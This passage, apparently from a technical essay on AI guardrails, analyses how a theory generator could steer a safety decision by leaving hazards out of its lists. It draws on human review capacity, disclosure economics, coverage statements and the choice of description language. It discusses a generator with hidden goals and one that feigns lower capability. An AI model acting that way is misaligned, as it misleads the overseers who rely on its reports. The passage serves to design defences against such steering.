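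Siddique models each effect as a fraction of the reviewer's ability that remains. If the AI finds a share a of all hazards, a person working alone finds a share h, and s is the product of the four fractions, the share that they find together is

a + (1 − a) × s × h

Siddique's illustrative values are 0.65 for a, 0.85 for h, and 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for the four fractions, which makes s about 0.10. The AI and its reviewer then find 68% of hazards, compared with 85% for the person alone. By this formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards for the two to match the person alone. The paper gives 74%, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

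The result depends heavily on these fractions, which, as Siddique acknowledges, nobody has measured in safety work. If each were 0.9, the combination would find 84.5% of hazards, almost the same as the person alone. The case against AI-first review also weakens as the AI improves. An AI that found 95% of hazards would find more than the unaided person even if its reviewer added nothing.

For steering by omission, though, the share of the AI's omissions that the reviewer catches, s × h, matters more. With Siddique's values, this share is less than 9%, and it doesn't rise as the AI improves. A generator could therefore produce a more complete list than an engineer has ever seen and still choose almost freely which few theories to leave out.

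The studies of AI-assisted hazard analysis that Siddique reviews mostly assess what the AI listed. One found that 64% of the responses contained useful information. In another, 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four language models were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of ChatGPT-4's entries. These percentages don't measure how many hazards the AI missed, and the systems are now old. A field experiment with 758 consultants gives more direct evidence that AI advice can mislead. The consultants did 19 percentage points worse with AI help on a task beyond the AI's abilities, though the task was not to list hazards.

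Gettys and colleagues describe an experiment that tested the narrowing effect on people, without AI. Participants guessed what a place might be from three clues: people stay only briefly, it has unusual smells, and it opens only during business hours. Those who first received the suggestion "bakery" tended to think of restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops, while those who first received "dump" tended to think of chemical plants and public toilets.

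Suggestions did not always narrow people's thinking. A suggestion that fitted the interpretation most people would have chosen anyway made little difference, but one that fitted a less obvious interpretation led people to produce many more hypotheses of that kind and fewer of the usual kind. So a generator that includes one unusual theory can help its readers think of others like it. By the same reasoning, if the firmware list contains only brief restarts and normal operation, its readers are less likely to think of alarms that fail silently.

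### Improving the reader's chances

The simplest precaution is for readers to write their own lists before they see the generator's. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a procedure for intelligence analysts, similarly begins by identifying all the hypotheses that deserve detailed study, before evaluating any of them. In the third apartment experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and those who later saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment differed from the others in several ways.

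In Siddique's model, a person who lists hazards first and then asks the AI for gaps ends up with 90% of the hazards. Three people and an AI who all work separately find 88%. The order of these two results means little, because only the second calculation allows for blind spots that everyone shares.

Writing a list first protects the reader's own ideas without adding new ones. Gettys and colleagues tested a computer aid that showed people a list of likely subjects, which the researchers had pooled from many people's suggestions. After writing their own lists, participants could add entries from the computer's. The chance that an adviser's list contained the right answer rose from 51% to 60%. But the hypotheses that participants had thought of and the computer had not listed had a total probability of less than 1%, so the human lists added almost nothing to a broad list compiled in good faith.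 They would be useful mainly if a generator left out something that people in the field commonly think of.

Several lists are better than one if people write them separately. In another version of the task, one person's list had a 34% chance of containing the right subject. The chance was 43% for four people who talked to each other and 54% for the pooled lists of four people who worked alone. A hospital with four engineers should therefore collect their lists before they meet.

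Asking one question can also help a reader consider other explanations. In the study of the unknown place, the researchers asked some participants for a hypothesis that fitted the clues "for another reason". Among those who found one, the bias from the suggestion almost disappeared. An engineer reading clean test logs could ask what else would explain them, and might answer that nobody had tested the alarm on a low battery.

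Guide words make such questions systematic. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines each function of a system with words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". With four functions of the pump (flow, alarm, display and network link), these six words produce 24 questions. One of them is "no alarm", which leads the team to ask when the alarm might fail. The team only has to recognize that the danger is possible, not remember it unprompted. Like any grid, guide words help only with functions that somebody has listed.

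Slovic and colleagues collected common ways that experts overlook possible causes of disaster, and reviewers could use these as further prompts. Experts forget that operators make mistakes, that parts interact, and that one event can disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. A reviewer of the firmware list could ask whether the update would affect the alarm and its backup at the same time.

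Choosing reviewers who are good at generating hypotheses may help too. In the Oklahoma studies, the number of good hypotheses people produced was only weakly related to their general intelligence. It correlated more strongly (0.51) with their scores on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects such as a coat hanger.

### A reading budget

All of these methods take time, which limits how many theories a person can check. The table uses two illustrative speeds, fifteen seconds and three minutes per theory, and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. Fifteen seconds is enough to read a sentence and decide whether it is absurd. Three minutes might be enough to follow a short theory's reasoning and compare it with a few log entries.

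| List | Theories | At 15 seconds each | At 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened firmware list | 2 | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |
| GPT-5.5's register in one materials-science run | 16 | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Long list with the alarm theory at entry 340 | 400 | 1.7 hours | 20 hours |
| Template for update faults | 9,000 | 37.5 hours | 450 hours |
| Near-optimal decision trees for Monk2 | 100 million | 208 working years | 2,500 working years |

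People can read a short list of theories carefully, but omissions are easiest in a short list. Asking for a longer list reduces accidental omissions, but the list soon becomes longer than anyone will read. A generator can also fill all the time readers have with harmless theories.

The number of decisions matters as much as the length of each list. Suppose a guardrail screens 1,000 actions a day, with ten theories for each. At three minutes per theory, reading them all takes 500 hours, a full day's work for about 63 people. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes writing their own list of theories and 30 minutes reading the generator's can check about ten actions a day, or 1% of them. If one action each day has a dangerous omission, and the reviewer's own list would include the missing theory half the time, a reviewer who picks actions at random will catch one about every 200 days. Reviewers would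 do better to focus on the actions that could cause the most harm, if they can identify those without relying on the generator.

How a reviewer should use the time depends on which checks people can do well.

| Check | How reliable it is | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Does a listed theory's prediction follow from its premises? | Good | The theory is short |
| Does a listed theory fit a particular observation? | Good | The reader has the data |
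| Is a particular alternative on the list? | Good | Somebody names it, and the entries are precise |
| Does the list include the dangers that specialists usually name? | Fair | Several specialists write separate lists first |
| How much probability belongs to unlisted theories? | Poor | Experts do better than novices but still guess too low |
| Is there a serious theory that nobody has named? | Very poor | An anomaly or a gap in the data points to it |

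The third check takes seconds with a search function, but an engineer looking for the alarm theory may wrongly count it as listed after finding a vague entry such as "the firmware sometimes disturbs normal operation". An engineer with an hour to check the firmware update could usefully spend the first half using guide words to identify dangers and the second half searching the generator's list for each one. An engineer who spent the whole hour on the two listed theories would probably find, correctly, that both were sound, but would not have looked for missing ones.

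## When silence can count as evidence of an omission

A reader who can't name a missing theory may still learn something from its absence from a list. If a car dealer has an inspection report and refuses to show it, a buyer can guess that the report is bad without knowing what is wrong with the car. If the same reasoning worked for theory generators, an engineer could distrust the two-theory firmware list without having to think of the alarm.

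### Why sellers disclose

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 6, each equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3.5, so sellers with a 4, 5 or 6 would do better by disclosing. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which is worth 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 would disclose as well. That leaves 1 and 2, worth 1.5 on average, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 then have no reason to disclose, so buyers pay 1 when a seller says nothing.

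Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a box of apples. Buyers can see the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted how many are inside. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman proved that even a monopolist who will never sell to the same buyers again can't mislead them by staying silent.

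Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but can't falsify them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant. Milgrom pointed out that the model makes an extreme assumption, that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

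The result therefore requires that sellers can prove what they disclose at little or no cost, and that buyers know what a seller could disclose and that the seller has the information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost would leave some sellers worse off than if buyers assumed the worst about them. If proof costs 0.4, a seller with a 2 keeps 1.6 by disclosing, compared with 1 by staying silent. If proof costs 1.2, the same seller would keep only 0.8 by disclosing, and so stays silent.

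### Sellers who may not know

The condition that buyers know the seller is informed fails more easily. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. One reason is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast. Managers without one can't prove they have nothing to report, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

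Take 30 sellers, of whom 24 know their product's quality, four at each level from 1 to 6. The other six don't know, and their products are worth 3.5 on average. If the informed sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent, buyers face 14 silent sellers whose products are worth 33 in total, or about 2.36 each. A seller with a 2 gains by hiding among them, while a seller with a 3 does better by disclosing. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, give the general formula:

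Price after silence = P(informed | silence) × average hidden quality + P(uninformed | silence) × overall average

| Chance that a seller knows the quality | Qualities that informed sellers hide | Price after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 at most | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 1 and 2 | 2.36 |
| 40% | 1, 2 and 3 | 3.13 |

A seller's silence is nearly as strong a sign of poor quality as a bad report if the seller very likely knows the quality, but buyers learn little from it if the seller probably doesn't.

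The same problem arises when buyers know that a seller has some evidence but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that trades privately before it seeks investors. Investors don't know how long it has been trading, so the fund can leave out a bad early stretch and present itself as younger than it is. Like the shortened list of firmware theories, the shortened record contains only true information.

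### Laboratory tests

Even when all the conditions hold, people must draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and must either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and receivers should guess 1 after silence.

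Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so hiding a low number made sense. Receivers made this mistake when they got no repeated feedback about what silent senders had hidden.

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran a version of the game as the control condition in an experiment. Senders revealed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. If all five numbers were equally common, nearly four-fifths of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s, and the average hidden number was probably about 2. Receivers' guesses after silence were close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if they had learned nothing from the silence.

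Farina and Leccese also tried giving senders two secret numbers, so that a receiver might see one number next to a blank. Senders expected this to make receivers more suspicious, and the share of 1s and 2s that senders revealed rose to 33.4%. But receivers were no more suspicious. This is a bad sign for formats that rely on readers noticing an empty slot, although they might still influence a generator that expects readers to notice.

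Other attempts to make receivers more sceptical have also failed. Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, gave pairs of receivers up to 60 seconds to discuss each guess. In a separate condition, they presented the number as a restaurant's hygiene rating, which its owner could display or not. Neither change lowered receivers' guesses significantly. Senders with middling numbers would have earned more by disclosing more often.

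Hagenbach and Saucet found in *Motivated Skepticism* that people were even less sceptical of silence when scepticism would lead them to a conclusion that reflected badly on them. An engineer who helped write the firmware may therefore be a poor judge of what a list of its dangers leaves out.

According to Farina and Leccese, several experiments found that play moves toward full disclosure as people learn from feedback. They also cite two experiments in which senders might be uninformed, and the results broadly matched Dye's theory. But someone reviewing firmware updates rarely gets such feedback.

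### Silence from a theory generator

In the firmware case, a disclosure would be a theory together with its score. A generator that had examined the alarm theory and found little support for it could report that. If readers could count on such reports, a list that omitted the alarm theory would suggest that the theory had scored well. The same conditions as in the market determine whether readers can count on them.

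A program can recompute how well a formal theory fits the logs, so a generator can prove a low score. Free text is often too vague for such a proof. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no precise meaning. The entry "the firmware sometimes disturbs normal operation" is also too vague to verify, and a generator could write it whether or not it was hiding the alarm theory.

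A generator can write another sentence with almost no effort, but a person needs time to read it. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a product has six test scores and the buyer sees a 6 and a 5, the other four could be anything up to 5. Someone who reads ten theories out of 400 learns just as little about the other 390.

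**What the generator could have reported.** Grossman's buyers can see the size of the box, which limits what it can hold. Free text has no such limit, and it can always express some disastrous theory. A reader who assumed the worst about everything the list didn't mention would block every update, as a large catch-all reserve does. The small grammar for alarm failures is limited to 19 distinct theories, so an engineer who receives scores for 18 can see which one is missing and be suspicious of that one alone.

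The generator's silence about a theory is stronger evidence of an omission when the generator is more likely to have examined that theory. Suppose an engineer gives the alarm theory a 20% chance of being well supported by the data and finds no mention of it. Assume that the generator reports the theory if it has examined it and found little support, and otherwise says nothing. If there was a 99% chance that the generator examined the theory, its silence should raise the engineer's 20% to 96%. If the chance was 50%, the engineer's estimate should rise to 33%, and if it was 10%, only to 22%. Generators often overlook valid hypotheses without any motive, as the puzzle experiments with language models showed, so silence about a free-text theory is usually weak evidence. A generator with something to hide would also benefit from seeming less capable than it is.

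Buyers also know that sellers want a high price, but a reader may not know which outcome a generator is steering toward, if any. A generator steering toward blocking a harmless firmware update could leave out the theory that the firmware works as documented. A reader who assumed danger whenever a theory was missing would then help block the update.

A guardrail's answer is also cruder than a price, because it can only permit or block. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that sellers can withhold some information in markets where buyers have only a few choices. Suppose the price is fixed and buyers accept any product with an expected quality of at least 3. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect 3.5 and buy. Sellers with a 6 gain nothing by proving it, and if they stay silent, buyers can't tell them from sellers with a 1. Similarly, a generator steering toward installing an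 update gains nothing from lowering an estimate of 1.4%, which is already under the threshold. But a guardrail is a program, so its developers can set a stricter rule in advance that blocks any action for which the generator hasn't accounted for certain theories.

### Required coverage statements

A format can turn this rule into a required sentence. For the firmware update, the sentence might be "This list includes every theory with at most two conditions whose posterior is at least a tenth of the best theory's." The sentence would also have to identify the grammar, the logs and the scoring rule. The guardrail blocks the update if the sentence is missing. If the sentence is there but the generator has left out the low-battery theory, the sentence is false, and a program that enumerates the grammar can prove that.

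The main advantage of a coverage statement is that nobody has to be suspicious. The laboratory receivers made mistakes because they had to imagine what a silent sender might have seen. A program can check a coverage statement by comparing two lists.

The statement also avoids the need to find out what the generator knew. "I have reported everything I know" is a claim about the generator's internal state, and it may be impossible to verify. "Every theory up to this size was scored" is at least partly a claim about a finite set of theories. If the list has to include the scores, a program can recompute them and check for missing or wrong ones. If an engineer then comes up with the alarm theory, it shows that the generator asserted something false, which is a reason to recheck its other lists. Without the statement, the alarm theory would show only that the list is incomplete, since the generator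 may never have come up with it.

The developers should set the size limit. If the generator chose the limit, it could truthfully report that it had covered every theory with one condition, and still leave out the alarm theory, which needs two (the new firmware and a low battery). As with the apple box, a reader should suspect a generator that stops at one condition when it could have gone to two. But it may have stopped because it had little computing time, and the reader can't tell whether that was the reason, as in Dye's situation.

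All of this works even if the generator isn't self-interested. If Scientist AI's training works as intended, its generator will have no goals, so the argument that good sellers will separate themselves from bad ones won't apply to it. But its coverage statement would still be false if its search failed or its training led it to neglect battery faults, and the same program would detect the error.

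A coverage statement is much weaker when nobody has the resources to check it. A generator could claim to have scored all 35 billion formulas with ten operations after scoring a few thousand, and people would find out only if they happened to find a counterexample. It could also truthfully report that it had scored 2,000 theories and listed the best, leaving the rest unexamined.

Rewarding disclosure doesn't solve this, because a generator can disclose only what it has looked for. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) studies senders who decide in secret which experiments to run. It finds that in equilibrium they disclose essentially everything they learn, but they still choose what to investigate. A generator that never checks for low batteries can disclose all its results and still produce the same reassuring list.

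If a theory exceeds the size limit or doesn't fit the format, a reader can't treat silence about it as evidence of anything and has to rely on a catch-all reserve or some other precaution.

Grossman's paper suggests one such precaution for claims that are too hard to verify. A car's build quality is hard to prove, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Similarly, the company that supplies a theory generator could accept liability for any harm whose cause was missing from the list. This would give the company a reason to look for omissions that its customers can't see, even in free text. But the company would pay only after a patient had been harmed, and its liability would not deter a generator whose goals differed from the company's.

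## What a readable format stops a theory from saying

A coverage statement can be true even though the alarm theory is missing. If the required format has no way to mention the battery, a program can check every theory the format allows without finding the alarm theory. So a format can exclude theories even when the generator is honest and the search is complete.

Hard exclusion happens when the format can't express a theory at all. For example, a causal diagram that allows each effect only one cause can't express a theory in which an effect has two. Soft exclusion happens when the format can express the theory, but only at such length that a prior favouring short theories gives it negligible probability. Enough data can overcome soft exclusion but not hard exclusion, because a theory that can't be expressed is never on the list.

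### The cost of two extra words

Suppose a format builds theories from a list of 1,024 words, so that picking each word takes ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the list has a word for "restart" but none for "low battery", the alarm theory might need three words, such as "charge nearly gone", instead of one. The two extra words add 20 bits to the theory's length, so the prior divides its odds by 2²⁰, or about a million.

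In the firmware case, a much smaller handicap would change the decision. The table assumes the other two theories keep their original lengths.

| Extra bits for the alarm theory | Its posterior | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 13.1% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.0000002 | 1.4% |

Adding two bits, a fifth of a word, to the theory's length brings the estimate below the 5% threshold. With 20 extra bits, the guardrail behaves as if the generator had left the theory out, even though the theory is listed in plain English. Adding the same 20 bits to all three theories would change nothing, because only differences in length affect the odds.

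Restoring the alarm theory's original odds takes 20 bits of evidence, meaning observations about a million times as probable under the alarm theory as under its rivals. In the trial ward, one silent alarm had a probability of 0.6 under the alarm theory and 0.001 under the others, a ratio of 600, or about 9.2 bits. One silent alarm raised the alarm theory's probability above 0.99 without the handicap. With the handicap, the first silent alarm raises it only to about 0.0001, the second to 0.08 and the third to 0.98. The guardrail would block further updates after the second failure, but it has no such evidence before the first installation.

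A short theory can also be rated too low because its predictions take a lot of computation. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations are compact but impossible to solve exactly for large molecules. An estimator with limited computing power would underestimate how well those equations fit the data, and would rate the approximations of chemistry higher. That is usually sensible, but the estimator would also underrate a theory that predicts a hazard only through a long simulation of the pump's power circuit.

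### Changing the language

The usual reassurance about the choice of language is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every text,

shortest description in A ≤ shortest description in B + c

To prove this, a programmer writes an interpreter for B in language A. Any B program can then run in A with the interpreter in front of it, so the constant c is the interpreter's length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example, and notes that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough texts.

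Readable theories are short, so the constant does matter for them. A constant of 100 bits allows a theory's prior to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the field, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on measuring the complexity of short sequences, calls the dependence on language a fundamental problem for such sequences, since any sequence is as simple as possible in some language. By the same reasoning, whoever picks the language can make a favourite theory the shortest one. The theorem also applies only to languages powerful enough to contain an interpreter for each other. A format limited to one-page causal diagrams can't contain one, so there may be no constant at all.

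For a system that only makes predictions, changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. That doesn't limit how serious each error is, and a single one could kill a patient. Agents don't have even this protection. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable theory by its length and acts on the result. They found that an unlucky or adversarial choice of language can make it misbehave drastically. Scientist AI isn't an agent, but its guardrail decides what an agent may do, and an early mistake may be impossible to undo.

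One suggestion for agreeing on a natural language for theories is to accept only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language, but then somebody has to choose the reference language. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal leaves the choice of language open.

Averaging the prior over several languages would help. With two languages weighted equally, each theory's prior is at least half its prior in the language that suits it better. If the alarm theory is short in one language and 20 bits too long in the other, it loses one bit instead of 20. The estimate is 7.9%, and the guardrail blocks the update. Someone other than the generator would have to choose the languages. The protection also weakens with many languages, since a theory that is short in only one of eight loses up to three bits.

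### When nobody can write the true theory

LawZero's mid-2026 design rules out this case by assuming that the system's language can express at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the language includes mathematics and computer code of unlimited length. Such a language could express every known scientific model under the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

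That is plausible, but nobody can read code of unlimited length. If developers require that a trained person be able to follow every theory, they have to limit the theories' length or structure, which makes hard exclusion possible again.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what Bayes' rule does when the true theory is unavailable. As data accumulate, the posterior settles on whichever available theories are closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits per observation by which the truth predicts better than the theory. For an event with true probability p, to which a theory gives probability q, it is

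p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose a hospital has installed the update, and the new firmware's alarm fails in 60% of checks on a low battery and never otherwise. Low batteries account for 2% of checks, so the overall failure rate is 1.2%. The format has no term for the battery, and the only two theories on the list, both false, are that the alarm fails 1% or 3% of the time in all conditions. The divergence is about 0.0003 bits per check for the 1% theory and 0.0103 for the 3% theory, so each check adds about 0.01 bits in favour of the 1% theory. If the failures arrive at their average rate, the posterior changes as follows.

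| Alarm checks | Failures | Posterior of the 1% theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 250 | 3 | 85% |
| 500 | 6 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 24 | 99.9999% |

After 2,000 checks, the system assigns a posterior probability close to 1 to a theory that puts the failure rate on a low battery at 1%, when the true rate is 60%. The posterior is a fair comparison of the two listed theories, but a reader who took it for the probability that the 1% theory is true would be badly misled.

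Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't fix a set of models that doesn't include the truth. One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of one half, the odds after 1,000 checks would be 33 to 1 instead of about 1,075 to 1. This makes the system less overconfident, but both theories still predict a failure rate of at most 3% on a low battery, whereas a catch-all would leave room for a higher rate.

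The posterior can also become extreme when two theories are equally wrong. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) considered a fair coin and two false theories, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. One theory has a posterior above 99% in about 73% of datasets after 1,000 tosses and in more than 99% of datasets after a million, and chance determines which theory it is. If the first theory says 42% instead, it is slightly closer to the truth and eventually wins, but after 1,000 tosses the worse theory still has a posterior above 99% in about 15% of datasets. Yang and Zhu suggest that this explains why biologists' reconstructions of evolutionary trees so often have probabilities near 100%, even when different analyses support conflicting trees.

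Larger sets of theories don't necessarily solve the problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result about the closest theories to infinitely large sets, under certain conditions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports that when such conditions fail, the posterior can stay on bad theories forever, moving from one to another.

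A human reader can notice patterns that the format cannot express. If the logs record battery levels, an engineer can see that all 24 failures happened on a low battery, even though no theory on the list can express this. A required format should therefore include a free-text field where people can report such patterns.

### Do readable models predict less well?

If readable theories generally predicted worse, developers would be under pressure to abandon them even if they were safer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long disputed that they predict worse. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, but allows that some fields may need a black box.

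Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models often do well on data in tables, such as medical or financial records. The outcomes are noisy, so two patients with identical records may fare differently. Noise makes complicated models generalize badly, so analysts have to use simpler ones, and many of these perform about equally well. A large set of good models probably includes some that a person can read. Rudin restricts the argument to noisy problems and accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where there is little such noise because, for example, a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

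Recent benchmarks support part of this. TabArena compares methods on 51 datasets of tabular data. It gives them Elo ratings, as in chess, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. For each method, it also measures how much lower the best method's error is, averaged over the datasets. The figures below come from *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models.

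| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pre-trained network | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine, readable | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, readable | 949 | 35% |

An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each input, and sometimes a few for pairs of inputs, so people can plot the whole model. It predicts almost as well as XGBoost, a standard black box, and much better than the linear model. This fits Rudin's view that people see a large trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because they think of "simple" models as linear ones.

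But the newest networks are well ahead of both. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the tuned and combined version of LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, ranked third. In the newer table, it ranks 25th of 99. Elo exaggerates the practical difference, because a method that often wins by a small margin gets a high rating. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pre-trained networks are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than tree-based methods. It also reports that one family of these networks has better calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they give a 5% chance happen closer to 5% of the time. For a guardrail with a 5% threshold, calibration may matter more than accuracy.

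In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a pre-trained neural network beat a leading tree-based method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Predicting loan defaults is a typical noisy problem, so Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks hadn't made noticeable progress on many such problems "because they can't" now looks too strong.

People can use readable models to correct the data, an advantage that benchmarks leave out. Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than a simple one, and the simple one let power engineers see what the model was doing and point out problems in the data.

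Rudin's own explanation raises a more serious problem with omissions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and several colleagues, stresses that models with nearly equal accuracy can differ dramatically in their predictions for individual cases. Suppose 100 models fit the pump data equally well, but people can read only ten of them. All ten give a 1% chance of harm, as do 70 of the others, but the remaining 20 give 50%. The average over all 100 is 10.8%, compared with 1% for the readable ten. A format that admits only readable models would remove this warning without reducing measured accuracy, so a benchmark that scores average error on familiar data would not detect the omission.

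### Short theories with opaque calculations

People often cite protein structure prediction as a case where a black box beats human theory. Battleday and Gershman (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence for science* that the neural network AlphaFold2 cut the average error in predicted structures from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which made the predictions precise enough for biologists to use.

Yet protein folding has a readable theory. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that, in its natural environment, a protein folds into the shape with the lowest free energy. That shape is hard to calculate because a chain of N amino acids has roughly 8ᴺ possible shapes, or about 10⁹⁰ for a chain of 100. AlphaFold2 predicts the final shape without modelling how the chain reaches it.

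This supports Scientist AI's design, in which the theories are readable but the estimator that draws conclusions from them need not be. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large neural network. In such cases, a readable format doesn't exclude the true theory, but a reader can't check whether the prediction follows from it. Not every field has a short theory, though. For example, nobody has written down a compact theory of what makes a picture look like a chair.

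### Training models to be checkable

Developers can train a capable model to explain its answers in a form others can check, instead of choosing a readable model. In a prover–verifier game, a prover learns to write solutions that convince a weaker verifier, while the verifier learns to reject persuasive solutions with wrong answers. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that this training lowered accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, their checkable model got 60% of answers right, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a difference they called a legibility tax.

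Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, largely avoided the loss by using two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier. During training, the translator loses reward if it changes the answer or makes a wrong solution look convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the old way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The models were small and old, and the paper did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

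So a readable format doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the translator is only required to preserve the solver's final answer. In mathematics that is mostly enough, since a correct proof is convincing however it was found. With theories about the world, the solver might have considered the alarm failure and judged it unlikely, and the translator could still produce a clear, checkable argument that the update is safe without mentioning that failure. To prevent this, the reward would have to cover the alternatives the solver considered as well as its conclusion, and developers would need some way to know what those alternatives were.

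### Networks inside readable theories

The prior assigns an extremely low probability to the 2025 proposal's last resort, a theory that contains the settings of a neural network. A modest network with a million settings of eight bits each takes eight million bits to write. If it predicts each observation 0.1 bits better than the best readable theory, it needs 80 million observations to make up for its length. A large collection of photographs could provide that many, but records of rare pump failures could not, so this last resort helps least with unusual dangers.

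If a theory does include a trained network, the network can hide an alternative. Suppose a causal diagram has arrows from the firmware, the battery and the temperature to the alarm, and a trained network specifies how the three combine. A person can check that no arrow is missing, but can't tell from the diagram whether the alarm sounds on a low battery, because that depends on the network. With three inputs at ten levels each, a program can try all 1,000 combinations and print the results. But 20 inputs have 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to try them all, so someone has to decide which to try.

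The estimator may also use information that no listed theory contains, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it may be unable to express some of this information as statements. They worry mainly that a hidden goal could steer answers this way, but the unstated information may also be useful as a warning. If the Predictor's direct estimate of harm is 9% and the stated theories imply 1.4%, the difference is a reason to look for something the theories omit. Forcing every estimate to follow from readable theories would block hidden influences, but it would also remove this warning.

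### Who chooses the words

Every format has basic terms that someone has to choose. Battleday and Gershman describe how this affected the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals lost a substance called phlogiston when heated, which made it hard to explain why heated lead gained weight. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier argued that part of the air combined with the metal. But most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air could take part in chemical combinations at all. "Oxygen" was not a valid entry in their system, so a format they designed would have excluded the right theory.

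The computer program STAHLp later rediscovered oxygen's role from two statements about mercury. Its designers had already decided that substances were made of other substances, which could include gases, and had chosen which two facts to give it. Battleday and Gershman argue that much of Lavoisier's achievement lay in making those decisions. Similarly, the program AI Feynman found Newton's law of gravitation from a table that already had columns for the masses, the positions and the gravitational constant.

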